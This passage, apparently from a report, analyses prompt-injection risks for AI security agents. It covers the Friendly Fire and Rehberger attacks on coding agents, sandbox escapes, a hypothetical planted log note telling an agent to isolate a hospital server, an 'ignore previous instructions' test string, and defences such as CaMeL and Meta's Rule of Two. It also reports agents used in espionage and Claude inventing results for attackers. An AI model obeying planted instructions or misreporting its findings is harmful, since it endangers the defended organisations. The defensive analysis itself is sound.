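Attack success rates measured in tests may also not hold in everyday use. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) examined coding agents working on poisoned repositories and found that the user's settings and wording affect how vulnerable the agent is. An agent that resists an attack when given a standard test request could therefore be compromised when a developer words the task differently.

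An organisation can at least estimate the potential damage from its own agent by listing everything the agent can reach. The list may be long. Microsoft (2026) describes automated build systems in which an AI reviewer may run alongside cloud credentials, keys to outside services and tokens for publishing software packages. An estimate that covers only the agent's owner also leaves out losses to other organisations. If an attacker stole a publishing token from the contractor who maintains the hospital group's booking website, they could send altered software to the contractor's other customers as well. One poisoned library could also harm many organisations at once, because their agents would all check the same files.

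Because so much is unmeasured, people's conclusions depend partly on which side they think should prove its case. Milanov and Khlaaf admit that the risks of defensive agents are difficult to weigh while the threat from attackers' agents is uncertain, and conclude that safety-critical organisations should hold back. Supporters of wide deployment think holding back is also risky, because attackers won't wait until the risks have been measured.

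### Vendors' responses and later tests

An ITPro journalist asked Anthropic and OpenAI about *Friendly Fire* for the article *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, but received no reply before publication. Neither company appears to have responded publicly since, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Both companies have released tests of the modes that the attack bypassed.

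Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) appeared a month after *Friendly Fire* and does not mention it. From 14 August, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans started in auto mode, which had been optional until then. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in auto-review.

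The test is some evidence against the view that nobody can repair the weakness in the model itself. When Trajectory Labs turned the approval checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, at least for these attacks. Because attacks on Anthropic's models rarely succeeded even without the checks, the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

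Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. If 4% of all comparable scenarios could fool the agent, a random sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Other kinds of attack may also do better, since Sonnet 5 resisted everything in this test but ran the planted program in *Friendly Fire*. Trajectory Labs used a slightly newer version of Claude Code, which may have helped. The type of attack may also have mattered. Trajectory Labs aimed for results such as stolen data and financial fraud, while Milanov and Khlaaf disguised their attacks as part of the job.

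OpenAI tested auto-review on artificial cases and published the results on its alignment blog. Daniel Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, reports (2026) that auto-review caught 99.3% of the prompt injections. Even at that rate, a determined attacker can keep revising an attack until auto-review misses it.

Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running on Opus 5, to execute his code. Opus 5 was one of the models with no failures in Anthropic's commissioned test. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tested three variants of the attack five times each in auto mode, and they succeeded in 60–80% of runs. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page, so it did not replicate *Friendly Fire*. Claude refused to run the site's program and wrote its own, which loaded a malicious file Rehberger had prepared.

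The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's figures but asked for independent confirmation. After Rehberger's result, he pointed out that in a few runs Claude discovered the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. He later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the website. That makes the result more worrying for defenders, since even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might have run the file.

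Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. By his paraphrase, the company replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience with a "best-effort classifier" and no guarantee of security. In its August announcement, Anthropic also acknowledged that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. So although Anthropic is far more optimistic about agents than the AI Now Institute, it doesn't ask customers to rely on the classifier alone where a mistake would do serious harm.

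### Earlier security software as an entry point

Security software gave attackers ways in long before it contained language models. Antivirus programs have to open files that strangers send, usually with extensive permissions. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, reported flaws in Symantec's antivirus products that an attacker could trigger just by emailing someone a file, because the software scanned the file before anyone opened it. A year later, he and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw in the malware scanner that Microsoft includes with Windows.

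Attackers have also used monitoring software as a way in. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, though the intruders went on to break into the networks of far fewer customers.

Organisations went on using antivirus and monitoring software after these discoveries, so supporters of AI agents can reasonably ask why agents should meet a stricter standard. One answer is that the older flaws were easier to repair. Microsoft fixed its scanner within days, which ended that attack for everyone who installed the fix. Milanov and Khlaaf believe that no comparable fix exists for language models. An attack through an agent may also take less work. The SolarWinds intruders had to break into the company's software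 production, whereas someone attacking an agent only has to plant a file where the agent will read it.

### Isolation and its flaws

Microsoft also reduced the damage that future flaws in its scanner could do by letting it run in a sandbox from 2018. Several people propose the same for agents. Mahammadli agrees with Milanov and Khlaaf that a model update won't solve the problem. He blames a setup in which one process combines untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. He would separate these and keep using AI for defence. In *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, Vaughan (2026) argues that Codex's default sandbox would have contained the planted program because it stops programs from using the network or writing outside the working folder, though he did not test this.

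Milanov and Khlaaf answer that sandboxes have flaws too, and that an attacker who can already run code inside one is well placed to exploit them. They cite two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox, both published in 2026. Two weeks after their paper, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further weaknesses involving software outside the sandbox that reads what the agent produces. Trail of Bits' escape test with GPT-5.6-Cyber suggests that escaping a sandbox may become easier as attackers' models improve.

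A sandbox can be worth having even if attackers sometimes escape from it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being hijacked in a year, and the attacker could then do $5 million of damage on the host machine, for an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If a sandbox stops 19 out of 20 attackers from reaching the host, the expected loss on the host falls to $25,000, though attackers may still do damage inside the sandbox. The published flaws show that some attackers could escape, but nobody knows whether one in twenty would or most would.

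A sandbox helps much less when the agent's ordinary output can cause harm. Even if the hospital group sandboxed its triage agent perfectly, the agent would still have to send out a verdict on each alert, and one wrong verdict could leave an intruder in control of the clerk's account.

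## The case for deploying agents on the assumption that they will be fooled

Supporters of the middle position accept what Milanov and Khlaaf demonstrated but don't conclude that organisations should keep agents away from untrusted content. Although an organisation can't measure how likely a hijack is, it can arrange the software around the model so that a fooled agent does little harm.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

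David C argued for this approach in a December 2025 post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins. He warned that a similar wave of breaches might follow if organisations build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

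David C calls the comparison dangerous, though. A security team that expects prompt injection to have a complete fix too may buy a filter and then give its agent powers that only such a fix would justify. He advises teams to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

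His own advice assumes the worst case, in which a planted instruction gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has. He therefore advises designers to constrain the agent with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software whose rules don't depend on a model's judgement. He borrows a test from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The hospital group wouldn't let an anonymous visitor to its booking website isolate a machine, so an agent that reads the visitor's requests shouldn't be able to isolate one either.

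Some risk remains even then, and David C says that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also recommends logging failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and the early failures may reveal the attack.

### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, released guidance written with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The agencies tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

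The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents clearly separated roles, such as an orchestrator that assigns work, a reader, and an actuator that carries out actions. They say agents should have no write access to logs. In one scenario in their guidance, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They also want software to check the agent's permission at every request, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend filters for prompt injection too, but say that controls on input only partly reduce the risk.

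The guidance refers readers to the US standards institute NIST's work on zero trust for the wider architecture. Under zero trust, being inside the network is not enough to give a user or device access. The guidance also recommends OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, for a list of threats to plan against. David C notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. The agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list concentrates on the models and may miss attacks that only work on agents.

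In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate asks for similar controls but is more encouraging. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as confidence grows, so agents could eventually do the riskier work that defenders want them for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a further problem, which Hardy's compiler also had: a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there.

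### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that a developer can check before deployment. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate with the outside.

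Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft.

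An agent at the hospital group that reads web-server logs, searches internal systems and isolates machines has all three. Taking away the untrusted input isn't practical, because reading logs is the agent's job. The IT staff could instead require the agent to propose isolating a machine rather than do it itself, or keep the agent away from sensitive systems.

The rule, strictly applied, also covers agents that seem harmless. Closing an alert changes the state of a system, so Microsoft's triage agent arguably has all three properties when it handles reported emails. An agent that looks up suspicious web addresses with an outside service is communicating externally, and an attacker could get it to hide stolen data in the address it looks up. Meta suggests allowing a travel assistant to use only addresses from trusted sources, and none it has composed itself. Meta also lets an agent switch to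 a different pair of properties during a session. For example, it could start with internet access and no sensitive data, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal systems.

Meta gives no measurements of how much the rule protects or how much work it prevents. It concedes that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it, and that the rule doesn't address less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. In a SOC, however, such misinformation could be a verdict that a real intrusion is harmless.

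### Separating the reader from the actor

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a stricter standard, arguing that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs that limit what an agent can do.

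The "dual LLM" design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. If the privileged model read the quarantined model's summary, the summary could contain a planted instruction, so designers have to prevent this. They can restrict the quarantined model's answer to something too simple to carry an instruction, such as a number or a yes or no. Alternatively, they can store the answer in a named variable. The privileged model can then include the variable's name in a ticket without reading its contents, and ordinary software inserts the contents when it calls the ticketing tool.

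A simpler version gives each document its own reader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. Each reader checks one file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its reader to misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how other files are classified or pass instructions to the model that writes the email.

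In another design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's calendar to their boss. A planted calendar entry could change the text of the email, but couldn't add a step or send the email to someone else.

### CaMeL

The calendar example shows a gap that remains after the separation. Planted text may be unable to choose the action but can still change the data that the action uses. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. It works in these steps, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain:

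1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, the interpreter calls a quarantined model that has no tools. That model returns the address as a value.
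4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the values it will use and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

One policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source, such as the user's own request. If a planted message tricked the quarantined model into supplying a password, the interpreter would still have a record of where it came from, and the policy would block the change. A sandbox can't distinguish between trusted and untrusted sources in this way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a planted instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

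*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% of the time against one with CaMeL. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to one. The agent with CaMeL had a utility, roughly the share of its tasks it completed, of only 27.5%. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injections, let 7.5% of attacks through and kept utility at 90%.

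PromptArmor looks like the better choice on those figures, but filters may do worse against attackers who adapt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, let an attacking model revise its injections based on which ones succeeded. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on one model. The revised attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. Ma and colleagues conclude that most existing defences are either insecure or sacrifice a lot of usefulness.

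An agent defended by CaMeL loses a lot of capability even when nobody attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 ordinary tasks without injections, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 the policies blocked a plan. They didn't run an undefended agent on the same tasks, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with CaMeL. They expect stronger models to write better plans.

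CaMeL is also slow. In *AttriGuard* (2026), it raised the average task time from 11 seconds to 165 with one model, and from 14 seconds to 105 with another. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, the median task used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. The increase is much greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, mostly because the planner had to write long programs to cover everything the screen might show.

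Someone also has to describe the format of each tool's output, because the planner writes code to process that output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job for an organisation. It would be a bigger job for a SOC that collects logs from dozens of products.

### Fixed rules around a model

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, designed a defence specifically for security operations centres. They assume an attacker who can plant text in logs or in the outside threat-intelligence feeds that a SOC consults. An alert passes through four stages:

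1. Fixed rules in Wazuh, an open-source program that collects logs and raises alerts, search for known injection phrases, encoded text and excessive length. They mask or cut whatever they find.
2. A language model checks whether the alert still contains an attempt to give it instructions. If it does, the system blocks the alert.
3. The model analyses the alert and chooses one of four actions: block a network address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing.
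4. The model checks its own answer for the right format, an approved action and any attempt to run other commands.

When the system blocks an injection, it raises a high-priority alert, so analysts learn that somebody is attacking the agent.

In the first test, Gazani and colleagues replaced the username in a failed sign-in with an instruction to ignore previous instructions, padded with random characters. The fixed rules caught it. The researchers then planted 20 more varied injections in alerts, of which the fixed rules caught three and the model's checks caught 18. Of the two the checks missed, one tried to misuse the agent's tools and the other made the model abandon its instructions. Twenty attempts on one small model are too few for a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the true share caught could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The researchers didn't measure how often the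 checks block harmless alerts or how much delay they add, so the loss of capability is unknown.

The final check may also protect less than it seems to. "Do nothing" is an approved action, so if an injection leads the model to classify an attack as harmless, the answer still passes the check. A decision to block the address of the hospital group's own laboratory system would also pass. A line of ordinary code that refuses to block the group's own addresses would prevent the second mistake, but it's harder to write a rule against wrongly doing nothing.

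Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which checks CaMeL's plan against a set of rules before any of it runs. They wrote seven rules for a simulated security operations centre, for instance that the agent must confirm which machine is affected before isolating it, and must have human approval. They then wrote seven unsafe plans, one to break each rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

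One of the seven rules requires isolation to happen eventually, which stops an attacker from persuading the agent not to isolate a machine. But a SOC that applied this rule to every alert would also isolate a machine for every false alarm. The rule guarantees a response by not letting the model decide whether to isolate, but making that decision is the reason for having a model in triage.

### One planted log entry in two designs

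The web server behind the hospital group's booking website logs every request, including a line in which the visitor's browser identifies itself. The visitor can write anything in that line. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the website and opens a command shell, a program for running commands, on the server. The intruder has also put a note in the browser line of every request. It says that these requests are part of an authorised test, and that the real attack comes from the patient-records server, which the reader should isolate at once.

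In a single-agent design, detection software notices the shell and raises an alert. The alert goes to one agent that can search logs, close alerts and isolate any machine. The agent fetches the last hour of requests, which include the intruder's note, so the model receives the note in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. If the note fools the model, the agent closes the alert, which leaves the intruder in control of the web server, and isolates the patient-records server, which cuts the wards off from their records.

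In a split design, the hospital group divides the work:

1. Ordinary software receives the alert, identifies the machine from the group's own inventory and fetches its log.
2. A reader, which is a model without tools, reads the log and fills in a form. The form has room for a verdict (attack, harmless or unsure), an attack type from a fixed list, and the line numbers of the evidence.
3. Ordinary software rejects any form that contains anything else.
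4. An actor, which may be another model or a set of rules, sees the form but never the log. It can isolate only the machine that raised the alert, and only if that machine isn't on a list of critical ones.

| The intruder's aim | Single agent | Reader and actor |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the patient-records server | Possible | Blocked, because the form can't name a machine and the server is on the critical list |
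| Use the agent's other tools | Possible | Blocked, because the reader has no tools |
| Take the booking website offline | Possible | Possible, if the reader wrongly reports an attack |
| Have a real attack labelled harmless | Possible | Possible |

Most intruders would care chiefly about the last row. The split prevents the agent from doing spectacular damage, but an intruder who wants to steal records quietly needs only the verdict "harmless". CaMeL has the same weakness. Its policy could block the isolation of a machine whose name came from the log, but a "harmless" verdict may lead to no tool call, leaving the policy nothing to check.

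Giving each log entry its own reader would stop the note from affecting how the system judges other visitors' requests. It wouldn't help much here, because the intruder put the note in every attack request. Separate readers would also miss attacks visible only across many entries, such as a password spray, unless ordinary software counted the failed sign-ins first.

The hospital group can still limit the harm from a false verdict. It could move alerts judged harmless down the queue instead of closing them, or have a fixed rule send every alert about a command shell on a web server to an analyst, whatever the reader's verdict. Both measures leave analysts with more alerts to read.

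Experienced analysts also miss some real attacks, so an agent that attackers sometimes fool could still do better overall. But an intruder usually can't choose which alerts a tired analyst gets wrong, whereas an intruder who finds wording that fools the agent may be able to reuse it in every attack until somebody notices.

Milanov and Khlaaf would reject even the split design, because the reader's output informs a security decision. Supporters of the middle position would accept it if something other than the reader has a good chance of catching the intruder later.

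### The objection that limits remove flexibility

Organisations buy agents because an agent can choose its next step based on what it has just found. Suppose an analyst investigating the radiology clerk's account finds a rule that forwards her mail to an outside address. The natural next step is to search for other accounts that forward mail to the same address, but nobody could have put that address in a plan beforehand. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most of them can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way.

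Attackers exploit this same flexibility. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user doesn't specify an action and leaves the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contains. Asking an agent to handle an alert as it sees fit is almost as open-ended, so designers probably can't keep all of the flexibility and remove most of the risk.

| Design | Measured protection | Measured cost |
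|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | None published | None published |
| Reader and actor, as built into CaMeL | Successful attacks fell from 17.5% to 2.5% | 27.5% utility in the same test; 49 of 97 tasks in another; 7 to 14 times the running time |
| Fixed rules and model checks in a SOC | The model's checks caught 18 of 20 injections | Not measured |

These figures support the objection for a general-purpose assistant, since few people would pay for one that completes half of its tasks or fewer. Triage may suit CaMeL better than the tested tasks, such as banking, travel booking and office messaging, because a SOC handles many alerts of the same kind and often has a playbook for them. That is only a guess, since none of these completion rates comes from triage.

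A low completion rate also matters less when people can take over the rest. If the hospital group kept agents away from untrusted content, its analysts would have to read all 1,000 alerts each night. A system that handled half of them correctly and returned the others would save the analysts a great deal of work, but it would have to detect its own failures. A blocked plan is obvious and can go to an analyst, but in the CaMeL test 22 of the 97 plans ran and did the wrong thing. At that rate, more than 200 alerts a night would be handled wrongly without any warning. These unnoticed errors may be a bigger problem for a SOC than the plans CaMeL blocks.

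The hospital group could also limit only the actions and leave the investigation free. An investigating agent could follow the forwarded mail from account to account with read-only tools and no way to communicate outside, which would satisfy the Rule of Two. Its findings would reach the actor through a form like the one for the web server. Strictly limiting containment would sacrifice little flexibility, because containment mostly involves a few standard actions, such as disabling an account or isolating a laptop. A fooled investigator could still waste time or reach the wrong conclusion.

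Similarly, an agent that tests code could run a stranger's library on an isolated machine that holds no credentials or private data, and pass on only a report. The program that Milanov and Khlaaf planted would still run, but it would find little to steal unless it escaped the machine.

The limits rule out an unsupervised agent that reads untrusted logs, searches sensitive systems and isolates any machine it chooses. Supporters of wide deployment want something close to this because it could respond fastest. How much the hospital group loses without such an agent depends on how many more intrusions it would stop by responding seconds or minutes sooner.

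## Does equal speed give equal results?

Supporters of wide deployment expect defenders' agents to cancel out the speed that attackers gain from theirs. Once an intruder has a foothold, the defender can stop the intrusion on the first machine only if

*detection time + decision time + containment time < breakout time*

### The race after a break-in

Suppose an intruder controls the radiology clerk's account and laptop. Detection software raises an alert after 5 minutes. An analyst needs 45 minutes to get to the alert and decide it is real, then 20 more to disable the account and isolate the laptop. An agent needs 2 minutes to decide and 1 to contain the intrusion. These figures are invented.

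| Response | Total time | 30-minute breakout | 5-minute breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 + 45 + 20 = 70 minutes | 40 minutes too late | 65 minutes too late |
| With an agent | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 minutes | 22 minutes to spare | 3 minutes too late |

With the agent, the hospital group beats an intruder who needs 30 minutes, where it would clearly lose without one. If the intruder also gets an agent and needs only 5 minutes, the hospital group loses again, even though its response has become almost nine times as fast and the intruder's attack only six times as fast. Detection alone uses up the 5 minutes, so faster decisions can't help. The hospital group would need an earlier alert or a way to slow the intruder down.

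If both sides speed up by the same factor, the same side still wins. If one side needs 70 minutes and the other needs 30, working seven times faster cuts those times to 10 minutes and about 4. Equal gains would put defenders back where they were before agents arrived.

A late response still has some value. An intruder who starts spreading to other machines after 5 minutes may have reached three of them by the time an agent responds at 8 minutes, but dozens by the time an analyst responds at 70 minutes.

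### Measured times

Most of the current figures come from companies that sell security products or services. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting and stopping intrusions, publishes breakout times for criminal intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response consultancy. The telecoms company Verizon studied patching at about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Qualys and Tenable (2026), which sell tools for managing software flaws, contributed data to the study. Qualys researcher Abbasi (2026) mentions more than a billion records of repairs in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

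| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, from first access to the first move to another machine | 29 minutes on average; fastest 27 seconds | Not given | CrowdStrike |
| Hand-off time, from one criminal group's break-in to a second group's access | Median 22 seconds | Over 8 hours (2022) | Kutscher |
| Time to exploit, from a patch's release to the flaw's first exploitation | Mean of about −7 days | 63 days (2018) | Kutscher; Google for 2018 |
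| Time to patch a flaw fully | Median 43 days | 32 days (a year earlier) | Verizon |
| Dwell time, from break-in to detection | Median 14 days | 11 days (2024) | Kutscher |

CrowdStrike's average can't include intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine, since those have no breakout time. If defenders got better at stopping slow intruders, the average would fall even if no attacker had become faster. The average also doesn't show how many intruders need less than the 8 minutes in the example, though some do. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

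The 22-second figure is for the sale or transfer of access between criminals. One group breaks in, and another takes over and may install ransomware. Kutscher says the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the second can start work at once. He advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. That would give a SOC even more alerts to handle urgently, which is an argument for triage agents. But he doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so criminals apparently achieved most of this speed without agents.

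The mean time to exploit has turned negative, which means that exploitation often begins before a patch exists. Faster patching can't prevent those early attacks, but the mean doesn't show how many flaws are exploited only after the patch. If attackers exploited half of the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the mean would also be −7 days, and prompt patching would still protect against the second half. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* includes an example from 2025, when at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch and three more did so afterwards.

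Meanwhile, organisations have become slower at patching. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. Since most of the listed flaws were not fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably leaves out unfinished repairs or counts each machine separately. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation also had roughly 50% more critical flaws to fix. Help Net Security points out that Verizon's data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so next year's figures may be worse.

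Many of the intrusions Mandiant investigated took far longer to detect than the 5 minutes in the example. When an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, responding an hour faster makes almost no difference. The median time to detection for espionage was 122 days. In 48% of all Mandiant's cases, the organisation did not find the first evidence itself. These cases probably overrepresent failures of detection, because organisations call Mandiant after serious intrusions.

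An agent can help here if it notices something in the logs that existing software misses. But some spies hide on network devices that can't run ordinary monitoring software, and Kutscher describes intrusions of this kind that lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so their agents couldn't read the logs from the early months of such an intrusion.

### The effect of many attempts

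Agents also let attackers try more often, and the small chances of a break-in add up, as they do for hijacks. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once, while one who only has time for five has about a 5% chance.

If defenders halve each attempt's chance of success to 0.5% while attackers double their attempts to 200, the probability of at least one break-in stays at about 63%. If attackers make 1,000 attempts instead, it rises above 99%. To keep it from rising, defenders need to reduce the chance per attempt as fast as attackers add attempts, and responding quickly after a break-in doesn't reduce that chance.

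Real attempts are not fully independent, so the calculation fits best when an attacker tries many different methods, or tries one method on many organisations that don't compare their logs.

### Attacks run largely by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 companies and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

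The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when Claude could exploit a flaw, when it could use stolen credentials to move further, and which data to take.

In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person reviewed its work for two to ten minutes. These times can't be compared directly with a breakout time, because much of Claude's work came before the foothold. They do suggest that the operators gained more from running many intrusions at once than from finishing any one of them in minutes.

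Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, which SC Media puts at roughly 10–17% of the targets. Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

Several security researchers doubted the account. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let others look for the same attack. Dan Tentler, quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), asked why models would do 90% of what attackers want when everyone else gets refusals and hallucinations.

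Anthropic has an interest in this story because it sells Claude and used the same document to urge security teams to adopt AI. Its admission that Claude invented results makes its account somewhat more credible. But it inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace and volume of requests, which outsiders can't check. The figure also measures effort, and a person who contributes only a few minutes may still make decisions that the attack can't continue without.

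Later cases are stronger evidence that agents can do this kind of work. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that a group broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with an agent's help at every stage. Trend Micro matched the group to one it already tracked, using indicators of compromise that other investigators had published for these intrusions.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August 2026 that attackers had used agents against the country's government agencies in July. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, the ministry said that the hackers had combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw, and that a government institute had issued alerts from 20 July. The ministry also warned that agents can use backup and test systems as stepping stones, according to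 Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

The Israeli security company Dream found that agents had compromised 85 accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records in four days, according to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026). Dream said it had recovered the agents' complete workspace, but it declined to share the data with Reuters. Reports differ on how far the attackers got. Lagonsin reports that they moved into Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, while The Straits Times mentions only that they scanned the agency for flaws.

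SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes the attack as fully autonomous, but the ministry described it as a hybrid. Cris Thomas of the code-security company Semgrep pointed out that somebody had to choose the target.

Four days would have been plenty of time for a defender who spotted the first stolen account and could contain it in minutes. But four days is much shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median, so an organisation with typical detection times might have noticed the attack only after the attackers had finished.

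In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further cases, which according to CyberScoop include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how they orchestrate their attacks, no longer by technical skill. Anthropic can observe only people who use its own models, so its cases don't show how common such attacks are.

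### Agents against agents in a contest

If both sides run the same model for the same length of time, neither has a faster agent. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches between two teams on the training platform Hack The Box. The teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had an administrator's password, while the attacking agents started with only a network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

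| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and the team kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks far easier than attack in the first two rows, and the difference is statistically significant. The advantage disappears once the defending agents have to keep services running. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost availability as a result. Uptime decided eight of the 11 matches that had a winner, and an attacker capturing data decided the other three.

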